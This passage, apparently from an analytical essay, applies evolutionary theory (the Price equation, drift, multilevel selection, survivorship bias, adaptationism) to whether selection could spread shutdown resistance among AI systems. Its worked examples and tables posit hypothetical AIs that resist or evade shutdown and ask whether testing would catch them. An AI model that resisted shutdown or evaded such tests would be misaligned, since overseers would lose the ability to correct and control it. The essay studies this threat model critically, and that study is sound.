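The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if there is no overall tendency. The transmission term measures how far offspring differ from their parents, with more weight on parents that have more offspring. Dividing by w̄ allows for growth or shrinkage of the whole population.

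The equation follows from simple algebra. The mean of the new generation is the average of z + Δz across parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring, w, which gives E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. This splits into E(wz)/w̄ and E(wΔz)/w̄. Subtracting the old mean, z̄, from the first term leaves (E(wz) − w̄z̄)/w̄, whose numerator is by definition the covariance of w and z.

The equation is only algebra, so it predicts nothing by itself. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, discusses critics who compare it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to know exactly this, and that the equation is valuable because it defines selection in full generality. It also shows what went wrong in the failed recipes. In the example of the six organisms, with heights of 1 and 2, selection raises the average by 0.25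 and transmission lowers it by 0.25, so the average does not change. Godfrey-Smith describes another case, from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which wealthier parents have more children and wealth runs in families, but children tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents. In Brandon's figures, the loss of wealth between parents and children exactly cancels the effect of selection.

### A worked example

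In a hypothetical population of 100 programs, 20 carry some trait, and copies of the other 80 never gain it. Each carrier leaves 1.5 copies on average and each non-carrier leaves 1.0, so there are 30 copies of carriers and 80 copies of non-carriers. Mean fitness is 110/100, or 1.1.

If copying is perfect, the transmission term is zero and the trait's share rises from 20 per cent to 30/110, or 27.3 per cent. The covariance is 0.08, and dividing it by 1.1 gives the increase of 7.3 percentage points.

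Now suppose that only 80 per cent of the carriers' copies keep the trait. That leaves 24 carriers among 110 programs, or 21.8 per cent. Selection still adds 7.3 percentage points because the carriers' advantage is the same, but faulty transmission takes away 5.5. The two effects balance when 1.1/1.5, or about 73 per cent, of the carriers' copies keep the trait. Below that level the trait's share falls, even though carriers still leave 50 per cent more copies each than the other programs.

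The advantage also shrinks in relative terms as the trait spreads, since mean fitness rises and carriers are competing more and more with one another. If the numbers of copies and the fidelity stay the same for many rounds, the share approaches a limit:

| Copies of carriers that keep the trait | Share after one round | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27.3% | 100% |
| 80% | 21.8% | 40% |
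| 70% | 19.1% | 10% |
| 60% | 16.4% | 0% |

So knowing that a trait is an advantage isn't enough to predict whether it will become more or less common. For AI, the transmission term includes whatever developers do to a model's successors, so retraining can make resistance to shutdown rarer even while the resistance protects the models that have it.

Developers can also spread a trait that gives no advantage. Suppose that all 100 programs leave one copy each, and the company adds the trait to a tenth of the non-carriers' copies. The share rises to 28 per cent, slightly more than under selection with perfect copying. Someone who saw only the shares before and after might attribute the rise to selection, although the company caused it deliberately.

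### Luck in small populations

These figures are averages, and chance matters more in small populations. Suppose the company has room for only ten programs, two of which have the trait, and it picks the next ten at random from a large pool of copies, 27.3 per cent of which have it. There is about a 4 per cent chance that none of the new ten will have the trait, and about a 20 per cent chance that at most one will. With 10,000 programs, the new share will almost certainly be within two percentage points of 27.3 per cent.

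Biologists call this kind of random change drift. Even a useless trait can spread to a whole population through drift alone. If two programs in ten carry a trait that doesn't affect copying, and the random draws continue long enough, the trait has a one in five chance of ending up in every program.

The workshop report *Natural Selection beyond Life?* points out that chance can also look like selection in the Price equation, because it can inflate the covariance between a trait and success. Gardner's remedy is to use each parent's expected number of offspring instead of its actual number. But it isn't always obvious what to count as chance. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, one type of organism leaves six offspring in warm years and four in cold ones, another type does the reverse, and warm and cold years are equally likely. The standard models of population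 genetics treat the changing weather as selection, but someone using the Price equation may treat it as chance. Either way, predicting which type will gain next year requires predicting the weather.

For drift, the size of an AI population depends on how many parts of it can succeed or fail independently. Agents that share one set of weights all stop together if the company withdraws the model, so the relevant size may be closer to the number of separate models, or of companies, than to the number of agents. In a population that small, a lawsuit or a successful advertising campaign could make a trait common even if the trait contributed nothing to that success.

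### Selection at several levels at once

Selection can act on genes, cells, organisms and groups at the same time, and may favour different things at each level. Lewontin's example is a gene variant in the house mouse. Males with one copy pass it to more than half of their offspring, because sperm that carry it outcompete sperm that don't. Mice with two copies die or are sterile. If the sterile form becomes universal in a small population, the population dies out. Selection among sperm therefore spreads the variant, while selection among mice and among populations holds it back.

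Biologists were slow to take such conflicts into account. According to Gardner, in the first half of the twentieth century they commonly explained traits by the good of the species, assuming that natural selection would favour whatever helped the species even if it harmed the individual. This is very close to the mistake Elster found in naive functionalism. Even if a trait does benefit the species, we still need to show that the benefit outweighs selection against the individuals who provide it.

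The selection term in the Price equation can be split into one part for selection between groups and another for selection within them. Suppose two companies run 100 programs each, and some of the programs spend time checking the others' work. There are 80 checkers at one company and 20 at the other. Checkers finish fewer tasks of their own, so each company copies them less than its other programs. But the company with more checkers does better work, wins customers and expands:

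| | Checkers before | Copies per checker | Copies per other program | Checkers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with many checkers | 80 of 100 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 120 of 160 |
| Company with few checkers | 20 of 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 10 of 90 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | | | 130 of 250 |

Checkers become less common inside each company, falling from 80 to 75 per cent at one and from 20 to 11 per cent at the other, but their share across both companies rises from 50 to 52 per cent. Selection between the companies adds 8.4 percentage points and selection within them subtracts 6.4. With slightly different numbers the overall share would have fallen, and Gardner stresses that neither level always outweighs the other. The argument that competition will make AIs helpful because helpful AIs make companies successful describes only selection between companies. Anyone making it also needs to know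 what happens inside them.

The balance may also change if lower-level units break free of the higher ones. A cancer is a population of cells that multiply at the body's expense, and it normally dies with its host. But Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, discusses cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that spread between animals. These cancers have outlived the animals they began in and kept evolving as separate lineages.

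### Selection of a trait and selection for it

The philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to explain a distinction that is important for prediction. The toy is a closed tube containing balls of several sizes. Discs divide the tube into levels, and the holes in the discs get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls get all the way down. The smallest balls are all green and none of the others are, so only green balls reach the bottom. In Sober's terms, there is selection of green balls but selection for small size, because their colour didn't help them get through. The distinction is just as useful where things reproduce, although the toy only sorts balls and doesn't copy them.

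A covariance can't show the difference, because in the toy, colour goes with success exactly as closely as size does. Godfrey-Smith therefore adds a causal requirement to the recipe. In this repaired version, a trait in a population with separate generations evolves by natural selection if three things are true:

1. The trait varies.
2. It covaries with the number of offspring, partly because the trait itself affects that number.
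3. The variation is heritable, with no general tendency for offspring to have more of the trait than their parents, or less.

Suppose, as before, that people keep AIs for their competence, and that the AIs avoid shutdown only as a side effect of it. Then there is selection for competence, and selection of shutdown avoidance only because it comes with competence. If developers found a way to make equally competent models that accepted shutdown, selection for competence would not bring the avoidance back. But if avoidance itself had been keeping models in use, any model that still had it would keep its advantage, and the trait could spread again.

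### Is "the fittest survive" a tautology?

Critics have often complained that "the survival of the fittest" is an empty phrase. If the fittest are just the ones that survive, the phrase means only that the survivors survive. *Much ado about 'n'othing* (Ramsey, 2026) gives a causal version of the complaint. The theory of natural selection uses differences in fitness to explain why some organisms leave more offspring than others. If an organism's fitness just is the number of offspring it leaves, that number would have to cause itself.

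Susan Mills and John Beatty gave the standard reply in 1979. They argued that fitness is a propensity to survive and reproduce, which is different from what actually happens, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. In an example from the philosopher Michael Scriven, lightning kills one of two identical twins and the other goes on to have children. The twins were equally fit, so the difference in outcome was due to luck. Ramsey shows how to calculate the propensity. If a wildebeest has a 30 per cent chance of no offspring, 20 per cent of one, 30 per cent of two and 20 per cent of three, its expected number of offspring is 1.4. On the original propensity view, that is its fitness, however many offspring it actually has.

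This kind of average can mislead when all members of a type do well or badly in the same generations. Suppose every A always has two offspring, while every B has one in a bad generation and three in a good one. If good and bad generations are equally common, both types average two. But over one good and one bad generation, an A lineage grows fourfold and a B lineage only threefold. After ten generations, the As have multiplied by 1,024 and the Bs typically by 243. If each B's luck were independent instead, the differences would largely cancel out in a big population, and the Bs would grow about as fast as the As.

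Many philosophers concluded from cases like this that variation in the number of offspring lowers fitness. Ramsey argues that they used the wrong average. Growth compounds over generations, so the right average is the geometric mean, which is about 1.7 for one and three. A type that alternated between one and four would have a geometric mean of two and match the As exactly. The debate over how to define fitness has become a debate over whether fitness is a cause or only a statistical summary, but both sides expect the Bs to fall behind. This matters for AI because all copies of one model may prosper or disappear together, so the model's average success in a typical year may overstate its long-run prospects.

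The propensity reply lets fitness count as a cause, but "the fittest tend to survive" is still not a discovery, because "fitness" now means a tendency to survive and reproduce. The discoveries are claims about particular traits in particular places, such as Darwin's suggestion that longer legs help wolves catch prey, which somebody could investigate and find false. Similarly, "AIs that resist shutdown will last longer" could turn out to be wrong, but "AIs that are good at lasting will last" can't, so the second claim gives no reason to expect resistance to shutdown or any other trait.

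### More and less Darwinian populations

Populations can meet Lewontin's conditions to very different degrees. In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith proposed placing populations in a "Darwinian space", with some close to the textbook cases of natural selection and others on the margins. Boudry and Friederich use this framework to argue that human direction takes AI development far from the textbook cases, and they list several of the space's dimensions.

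One is the fidelity of copying, which has to be high but not perfect, since perfect copying would produce nothing new. High fidelity matters most for complicated traits. In the worked example, a single trait could spread even though a fifth of the carriers' copies lost it. Suppose instead that an ability depends on 20 separate features and that each copy has an 80 per cent chance of keeping each one. Only about 1 per cent of copies would inherit all 20. At 99.9 per cent fidelity, 98 per cent of them would. Selection could therefore make AIs more awkward to switch off under conditions in which it could never assemble an elaborate skill at evading control. (Such a skill might still come from training or from the AI's own reasoning.)

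Populations also differ in how smooth their fitness landscape is. This is an imaginary map on which every possible design has a height that represents its fitness. Where the landscape is smooth, a small change in design makes a small difference to fitness, and many slight improvements can add up. Where it is rugged, most small changes are disastrous, and a much better design may be out of reach because everything between it and the current one is worse. (Even on a smooth landscape, selection may not reach the best design.)

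Another dimension is how much an individual's success depends on its own characteristics. When an animal grows, some of its cells multiply much more than others, mainly because of where they are in the body rather than because they are better cells. Reproductive specialisation matters too. In most animals only eggs and sperm give rise to the next generation, while in slime moulds the division between reproductive and other cells is much less clear.

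Traits can also be inherited from one parent, two parents or many sources. Bacteria pick up genes from unrelated neighbours, and companies take ideas from competitors. When this happens often, lineages become tangled, and a trait may appear in the descendants of individuals that never had it.

Plants and animals are textbook cases on most of these dimensions. Most computer viruses are not, because they copy themselves very accurately but have no source of new variation, so they can spread widely without becoming better adapted. Empires grow at different rates because of their own strengths, but they have no clearly defined offspring. Rainey sees today's large language models as somewhat similar. Companies retrain and update them, and improvements accumulate from one version to the next, but the models do not reproduce independently. Rainey calls this "persistence without descent".

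## Survival without reproduction

Selection can change a collection of things even when none of them reproduces. Granite is mostly feldspar and quartz, with some mica. As it weathers, the feldspar and mica turn to clay, while the quartz grains barely change and wash down to the shore, which is how most beaches form. The biologist Leigh Van Valen described this in 1989 as natural selection in the nonliving world, because the grains that remain are on average tougher than the original mixture. The philosopher Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, uses the example to ask how much of natural selection remains when nothing reproduces.

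Filtering is selection that removes some candidates without copying the rest. A company that turns off some of its AIs is filtering them, and the shutdown argument sometimes relies only on this filtering.

### Is lasting longer a kind of natural selection?

Much of the debate about this question has concerned Gaia, James Lovelock's name for life on Earth together with the air, water and rock it interacts with. According to the Gaia hypothesis, this system regulates itself in ways that are generally good for life, for instance by keeping temperatures steady. Bourrat (2023), in *A Pricean Formalization of Gaia*, mentions two standard objections, that there is only one Gaia and that it does not reproduce, whereas natural selection requires a population whose members reproduce.

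The biologist W. Ford Doolittle, an early critic, remembers finding Lovelock's book charming but "deeply wrongheaded about evolution by natural selection". He has since become much more sympathetic and now argues that survival alone can be a kind of natural selection. Suppose life arose on many planets and died out wherever it upset its own environment. The planets that still had life would tend to be the well-regulated ones, even though no planet had competed with another or left offspring.

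The philosopher Samir Okasha accepts that selection can act through survival alone, but he calls this weak selection and considers it uninteresting because it can't produce adaptations. Godfrey-Smith thinks it is artificial to extend Darwin's theory to things that don't reproduce. Bourrat replies that this reflects the theory's history and is no reason to exclude the simplest cases from a general account of selection.

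Some supporters of Gaia also criticise arguments from survival. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, call selection by survival almost a tautology. Applied to a single planet, it amounts to little more than the remark that if the Earth were uninhabitable, we wouldn't be here to discuss it. They think this version predicts nothing, although it is a useful baseline for judging other explanations. Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants for their distinct effects*, object, much as Elster might have, that earlier attempts to treat the Earth's chemical cycles as products of selection for persistence "lack mechanistic clarity".

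Philosophers have had a similar argument about functions. On a common view, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped animals' ancestors to reproduce. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, drops the need for reproduction. On his account, an activity is a function of a thing if it helped that thing to be retained while others in the population were not. Connections between nerve cells are a plausible example, since a growing brain keeps some and eliminates others.

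This seems too broad, because it might give the hardness of quartz the function of resisting the weather. *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) therefore defines a population as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. Grains of sand hardly affect one another in this way. AIs competing for limited computing power would, but AIs that a company judges one at a time against a fixed standard would not. Several critics have attacked the theory's reliance on populations. Predicting which AIs will remain, though, depends on how far filtering can change a group of AIs and what copying adds, not on whether resistance to shutdown has a function in Garson's sense or whether its spread counts as Darwinian.

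### Reproduction, heredity and memory

Bourrat separated these effects in a series of computer simulations. Each began with 5,000 entities, nearly all of which were randomly assigned a chance of surviving each round, between 0 and 99 per cent. In the simplest version, nothing could reproduce. The entities with poor chances disappeared first, and the rest soon disappeared too.

In the next version, a single entity could produce ten offspring a round, but its offspring couldn't reproduce. This only postponed extinction to about round 700. In the third version, Bourrat let reproducers pass on the ability to reproduce to at most a fifth of their offspring. The population shrank at first, but recovered to full size by about round 100 and stayed there. Each newcomer's chance of survival was still set at random, regardless of its parent's, and the share of entities with the best possible chance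 levelled off at about 5 per cent. The best survivors took over only when offspring inherited their parents' chance of survival. The third version resembles the company that filled its gaps with new AIs from the original source, where resisters stayed rare.

Adaptation may not require parents, however. *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, 2020) argues that a population can evolve adaptations if it replaces its losses and has "memory", meaning that the effects of past selection carry over to the replacements. One example is a model of animals and the microbes that live in them. The animals with the most helpful microbes multiply most, but their young pick up microbes at random from a common pool instead of inheriting a parent's set. Helpful microbes still become more common because successful animals contribute more of them to the pool. An AI company may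 do something similar when it trains a new model from scratch after seeing which of its old designs customers kept using.

### Why filters don't build complicated things

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) adapts an example from Richard Dawkins to compare two ways of searching. A combination lock has 23 wheels, each showing the letters A to Z, and opens on METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Someone who spins all the wheels at random once a second should expect to wait about 10²⁵ years. If each correct letter stays in place once found, the lock opens in about a minute and a half. Even if the letters have to be found in order, it takes only about ten minutes, because each letter takes about 26 tries and 23 times 26 is 598 seconds. Evolution has no target phrase, and the lock is only meant to illustrate how long it would take to reach something so unlikely.

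Adding more searchers helps surprisingly little, because every extra letter makes the search 26 times longer. A billion random tries can be expected to find a sequence of about six letters, and a billion people making a billion tries each can be expected to find one of only about twelve. Arthur uses this arithmetic to argue against the idea that Gaia is just a lucky planet. Arthur estimates that our galaxy has around a trillion stars, but a large number of planets does little to explain a system with many parts that all have to be right at once.

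Filtering, like checking the random spins, can pick out a complicated thing that already exists but can't improve it. Adding more filters doesn't help. Arthur points out, about a sieve much like Sober's toy with the green balls, that whatever reaches the bottom would also have passed through if the finest mesh had been the only one. To keep the correct letters while trying new ones in the other positions, a process needs a continuing supply of variation and enough stability to preserve its gains.

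Copying is the usual way to meet both requirements, but Arthur argues that it isn't the only way, since the lock meets them and is never copied. Arthur's living example is Pando, an aspen grove of about 40 hectares that is one organism with a shared root system. New trunks come up near old ones, and those in good soil last longer, so the grove gradually comes to fit the ground. Papale, discussing an earlier version of this example by the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard, objects that the trunks are in effect reproducing. Either way, Pando, unlike the quartz grains, keeps producing new variation close to what has already worked. A long-running AI agent that kept revising its own notes and tools might be more like the aspen. Arthur also counts neural network training as cumulative selection, in which the weights change.

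### The bound on filtering

How much can filtering alone do? Bayes' rule gives an exact answer:

P(trait | survived) = P(survived | trait) × P(trait) / P(survived)

The left-hand side is the share of survivors that have the trait. P(survived | trait) is the chance that something with the trait survives, P(trait) is the share of the original candidates that had it, and P(survived) is the share of those candidates that survived. Since P(survived | trait) is at most 1, the share of survivors with the trait is at most P(trait)/P(survived).

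Suppose that one candidate in a million has the trait and one in a hundred survives. Out of 100 million candidates, 100 have the trait and a million survive. Even if all 100 survive, they make up only one in ten thousand survivors. For most survivors to have the trait, fewer than two candidates in a million could survive. The bound holds for any number of rounds of filtering, provided that P(survived) is the probability of surviving all of them.

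Filtering supports a strong prediction that surviving AIs will have a trait only if the trait was fairly common to begin with or the filter is very severe. The filter must also favour the trait. If one AI in a million is kept at random, the filter is extremely severe, but AIs with the trait are no more likely to survive than the others.

The same limit applies to reassuring arguments. If 30 per cent of a company's candidate models are reliably docile and half of all the candidates pass its test for docility, at most 60 per cent of those that pass are reliably docile. To raise that maximum, the company needs a harder test or a way of making models that produces a larger share of docile ones.

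### Three predictions about shutdown

Suppose that the invented company with 10,000 AIs doesn't replace the ones it turns off, and that each month it still keeps 90 per cent of the resisters and 60 per cent of the rest. These are the numbers to expect, with the earlier case, in which it copied the survivors, for comparison:

| Months | Resisters left | Others left | Resisters' share | Resisters if the company copies survivors |
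|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9,900 | 1% | 100 |
| 6 | 53 | 462 | 10% | about 1,000 |
| 12 | 28 | 22 | 57% | about 5,700 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.4 | 97% | about 9,700 |

The resisters' share rises exactly as fast without copying as with it. But after a year only about 50 AIs are left, and by the forty-fourth month the expected number is less than one. The last resisters are also no better at resisting than they were at the beginning.

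Someone might make three predictions from this table, and they are easy to confuse. The first is that any AI still running after 20 months will almost certainly be a resister. This prediction is conditional on an AI lasting that long, and it can be nearly certain even when that is very unlikely. If only one AI in a million were a resister, there would be about a 1 per cent chance that the company had even one among its 10,000. The AIs would then most likely all be gone within two years. It would still be true that only a resister could last for ten years, but there would probably be no such AI. Similarly, it may be true that if AIs ever spread from computer to computer beyond human control, the ones that last will be hard to delete, but we can't infer from this how likely AIs are to spread in that way.

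Predictions about how common resistance will be depend on which AIs we count. After a year, the 28 remaining resisters are 57 per cent of the original AIs still in operation, but only 0.28 per cent of the AIs that the company started with. If the company then launches 10,000 new AIs from the original source, resisters make up about 1.3 per cent of all the AIs it is running. The survivors' traits matter for the future population only if the survivors make up a large part of it or if the feedback step carries those traits over to the new AIs.

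The remaining prediction is about what a given AI will do. From these figures, the best estimate is a 1 per cent chance that a newly launched AI resists, and a 57 per cent chance that one picked at random from last year's survivors does. These estimates apply only when we know nothing more about the AI. If engineers have found that a particular survivor is still running because it handles the payroll, and that it shuts down promptly when asked, the 57 per cent estimate no longer applies.

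### Why Sam can read

Another of Sober's examples bears on predictions about individuals. A school lets children into a classroom only if they can read at the level expected of eight-year-olds. The rule explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but not why Sam, one of the children inside, can. Sam can read because somebody taught him. If he had never learned, the rule would have kept him out, and he still wouldn't be able to read. Sober concluded in a 1984 book that natural selection explains what populations are like but not why any individual has its traits.

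The philosopher Karen Neander replied that Sober had treated selection as a single step. In cumulative selection, each round changes the starting point for the next. Without selection for simpler eyes, almost no one could have been born with complex ones. Neander therefore argued that past selection helps explain why an individual has good eyes.

Sober answered in 1995 that selection explains why one individual exists and another doesn't. If selection had gone differently, an individual with good eyes would never have been born, and another with worse eyes would have been born instead. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, quotes Sober's analogy that a diner's sweet tooth explains why a waiter brings dessert, but not why the dessert is cake instead of ice cream.

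Birch argues that Sober's test for a good explanation is too strict. Suppose leaves on the railway line in London and a drivers' strike in Paris both stop a traveller from reaching Paris. Ending the strike alone would not get the traveller there, yet the strike is plainly part of the explanation. Or suppose a dark moth's parents had the gene for dark wings, in a place where pale moths never live long enough to breed. If the parents had carried the pale gene, this moth would not have existed. Sober's test therefore implies that the parents' genes don't help to explain why the moth is dark, which Birch finds absurd.

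The dispute is hard to settle because both sides compare an actual individual with one in an imagined history. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, points out that both sides therefore need to say what makes these the same individual. This is usually easy. A runner who failed to finish a race is the same person as the one who might have finished it by training harder, because the two share a past. But if the histories diverged generations before the individual was born, there is no shared past. Training an AI is more like the runner's case, since the same model exists before and after each update and could have turned out differently. So even on Sober's view, selection among the cognitive patterns inside a model could help explain why that model has a certain habit.

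We can still make predictions if Sober is right about explanation. Anyone who knows the classroom's rule and sees Sam inside can be sure that he reads at the required level. Similarly, knowing that an AI has passed an accurate test can justify confidence about how it will behave in similar conditions, even though the test didn't cause that behaviour. The difference between selecting a trait and causing it matters when someone wants to change the result. A stricter rule gives the school a smaller class of better readers, but if the school wants more children to read, it has to teach them.

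### Evidence that comes only from survivors

Filtering can also lead to survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions from the things that lasted without allowing for the ones that didn't. An observer who met only the last of Cohen's ten communities might make this mistake. Someone who studied the company's 50 remaining AIs might notice that all of them wrote politely and infer that politeness had protected them, but the 9,950 that the company turned off may have been just as polite. Even the finding that 57 per cent of the survivors resist shutdown is no evidence that resistance helped them, unless we know that the figure was lower at the start.

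Researchers who study only released AI models don't see the models that companies rejected. If almost every released model accepts shutdown, the companies' training may reliably produce such models, or it may produce many that resist shutdown, with testing catching most of them. In the second case, whether the next released model accepts shutdown will depend heavily on whether the tests can still detect resistance.

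## When selection leads to the same result again and again

Even when selection is acting on a population and the survivors leave copies that resemble them, it may be hard to predict which trait will spread. In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that the theory of natural selection explains what has happened without predicting what will. As Leconte summarises the argument in *The predictive capacity of biological theories*, an organism's fitness depends on its environment, and nobody can predict how the environment will change, but biologists can find the reason a species flourished or died out once it has done so. Leconte adds that even an excellent grasp of biology would not have allowed dinosaurs to foresee their extinction.

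Scriven was arguing against Hempel, who thought explanations and predictions had the same logical form, since both derive an event from laws and starting conditions and differ only in whether anyone already knows the event happened. The biologist Ernst Mayr sided with Scriven, pointing out that nobody looking at the reptiles of the Permian period would have expected most of the thriving groups to vanish, or an obscure branch to give rise to the mammals. Mary B. Williams, who tried to derive predictions from axioms of natural selection, replied that the theory can predict what happens to populations even if it can't say which individuals will have a trait. Physicists likewise predict how a gas will behave without following each molecule.

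Williams's reply deals with chance but not with changes in the environment. Scriven's argument still allows conditional predictions. For example, we can predict that resistance will spread among insects if farmers keep spraying insecticide. Some of these predictions have worked very well and others have failed. Comparing them shows when knowing the selection pressure is enough to predict the trait that will evolve.

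### By-products and replacement stories

Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, attacked the assumption that nearly every trait is the best available solution to some problem. They began with St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. Four tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, lie between the arches. Any dome on four such arches has spandrels, and the artists filled these with mosaics. The mosaics fit so neatly that a visitor might wrongly think the architect had planned the building around them.

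Organisms have by-products too. A sign in a Boston museum suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* might have used its tiny front legs to help it stand. Gould and Lewontin accepted that the animal used the legs for something, but thought they had probably shrunk as a side effect of growth that enlarged the head and hind legs. Someone who knew only what helped tyrannosaurs to survive would have had no reason to predict small front legs.

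Even a trait that does help may develop in several ways. On rocky, windy coasts in the West Indies, the land snail *Cerion* almost always has a white, thick and squat shell. But Gould and Lewontin count two ways of growing a white shell, two of growing a thick one and three of growing a squat one, and all 12 combinations occur in the Bahamas. We can predict from the coast what the shell will be like, but not how the snail will grow it, because that depends on each population's history.

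Luck matters as well. A new mutation with an advantage of *s* has a chance of only about 2*s* of becoming established, because most new mutations disappear while they are still rare. Gould and Lewontin concluded that biologists can't assume the right mutation will eventually spread. This is a good objection when the mutation arises very rarely. With a 1 per cent advantage, a mutation that arises once has about a 2 per cent chance of becoming established. But if such a mutation arises 200 separate times, there is about a 98 per cent chance that it will become established at least once.

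Gould and Lewontin's most serious complaint was that when one story about a trait's usefulness fails, biologists tend to look for another of the same kind. In one study, David Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near the nests of two pairs, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked both the dummy and their mates the first time, but much less the next two times. Barash reasoned that males guard against infidelity most when it could still reduce the number of offspring they fathered. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males had recognised the same dummy. Barash could have checked this by showing it to other males for the first time after the eggs were laid.

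Another team then tried the experiment on eastern bluebirds and found no such attacks on mates. The team suggested that replacement mates were scarcer in this species, so males had to be more tolerant, and concluded that both studies agreed with evolutionary theory. They may have been right, but the theory could have accommodated either result, so it did not predict the one they got. Elster made much the same complaint about naive functionalists.

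### Testing whether selection is enough

Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, proposed a way to make such claims fail when they are wrong. An optimality model calculates which version of a trait would give the highest fitness, on the assumption that no force except selection matters much. Orzack and Sober separate three claims that people might make about a trait:

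1. Selection played some part in its evolution.
2. Selection was an important cause.
3. Selection is a sufficient explanation, and the trait is the best of the alternatives open to the population.

The sickle-cell gene variant fits the second claim but not the third. In places with malaria, people with one copy do best, but two such parents can have children with two copies or none. Selection keeps the variant common, but because of how genes are inherited, not everyone can have the best combination.

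Orzack and Sober accept the third claim only if the model's numbers match the data within sampling error. A match in the general direction is not enough, and without an agreed standard people see what they expect. They quote three assessments of the same data on wasp sex ratios. One book found that the predictions held "with incredible precision", another writer saw a close fit, and a third saw "a great deal of scatter".

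Individuals must also fit the model equally well. Suppose a model predicts that every wasp should dig its own nest 60 per cent of the time and enter another wasp's nest the rest. A population in which 60 per cent of wasps always dig and 40 per cent always enter would match the predicted average, but no wasp in it would behave as the model predicts.

Jane Brockmann, Richard Dawkins and colleagues had applied a model of this kind to real digger wasps. In New Hampshire, the predicted mixture of digging burrows and entering existing ones closely matched the observed one, and individual females did not differ significantly in how often they did each. In Michigan, the same model failed for the same species. Orzack's work on another wasp, *Nasonia vitripennis*, compared 12 strains from one population on three kinds of sex-ratio behaviour. Most strains changed their ratios in the predicted direction,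 but the ratios did not match the predicted values and the strains differed from one another. Selection was probably important in shaping this behaviour but not sufficient to explain it.

Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of other studies and found none with the data needed to tell the second claim from the third. They hoped that 40 or 50 proper tests would settle how often selection is enough, and said that 45 successes out of 50 would vindicate the view that it usually is. In *Testing Adaptationism* (2017), a reprinted reply, Brandon and Rausher call both the hypothesis and the test seriously flawed. One difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of traits from which to draw a fair sample, so the score would depend on which traits biologists chose to model. In *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, Potochnik adds that biologists seldom mean to claim that only selection matters.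 They often use a model just to represent what selection contributes.

That modest use is reasonable for explaining a trait, but it supports only the prediction that the trait will be more common than it would be without selection.

### Counting sons and daughters

Some of biology's best numerical predictions concern the ratio of sons to daughters. Ronald Fisher explained in 1930 why it is so often close to one to one. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have as many offspring in total as the females. In a population with 20 males and 80 females that produces 160 young, the average male has eight offspring and the average female two. Parents who produce extra sons then have more grandchildren, and any inherited tendency to do so spreads until males are no longer scarce. The reverse happens if females are scarce. This assumes that sons and daughters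 take the same resources to raise and that mating occurs across the whole population.

But an equal sex ratio is weak evidence for Fisher's argument. Half of a man's sperm carry an X chromosome and half carry a Y, which would produce roughly equal numbers of boys and girls even if selection had never acted on the ratio. Orzack and Sober point to stronger evidence, which is that boys outnumber girls at birth but the numbers are about equal when people begin to reproduce.

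William Hamilton made a bolder prediction in 1967. In many small wasps, a few females lay their eggs in one place, and the offspring mate there before the daughters leave. Brothers then compete for the same mates, so a mother wastes effort on extra sons. *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition* gives Hamilton's formula for the best proportion of sons as (*n* − 1)/2*n*, where *n* is the number of mothers. With one mother this is zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise her daughters.

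For example, suppose two mothers each lay 100 eggs, and count a mother's success as her daughters plus the females that her sons fertilise. If both mothers have 50 sons, each scores 100. If one of them has only 25 sons, she has 75 daughters and her sons fertilise a third of the 125 females, so she scores about 117, while mothers elsewhere in the population still score 100. Once every mother has 25 sons, each scores 150, and a mother who switched to 20 or 30 would score about 149. Hamilton's formula gives the same proportion of sons, 25 per cent.

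*Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* reports typical ratios for wasps that breed inside figs:

| Mothers in one fig | Sons predicted by the formula | Typical share of sons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 40% |
| Many | close to 50% | levels off near 50% |

This is an impressive match for so simple a formula, but it is partly luck. Inbreeding makes a mother wasp more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons, which should push the ratio further towards daughters, according to *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*. Adding such details to the formula can worsen the fit. In a chapter discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptationism and Optimality*, Herre, Machado and West conclude that fig-wasp ratios support the direction of the model's predictions but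 seldom the numbers.

The wasps can behave this way without anything like Hamilton's formula, because they lay most of their male eggs first and each lays fewer eggs when others are present. Sons therefore make up more of a smaller brood. A wasp that laid few eggs for some unrelated reason might have too many sons for her situation. The model predicts well in ordinary figs, but predicting what wasps will do in strange conditions requires knowing the rule they actually follow.

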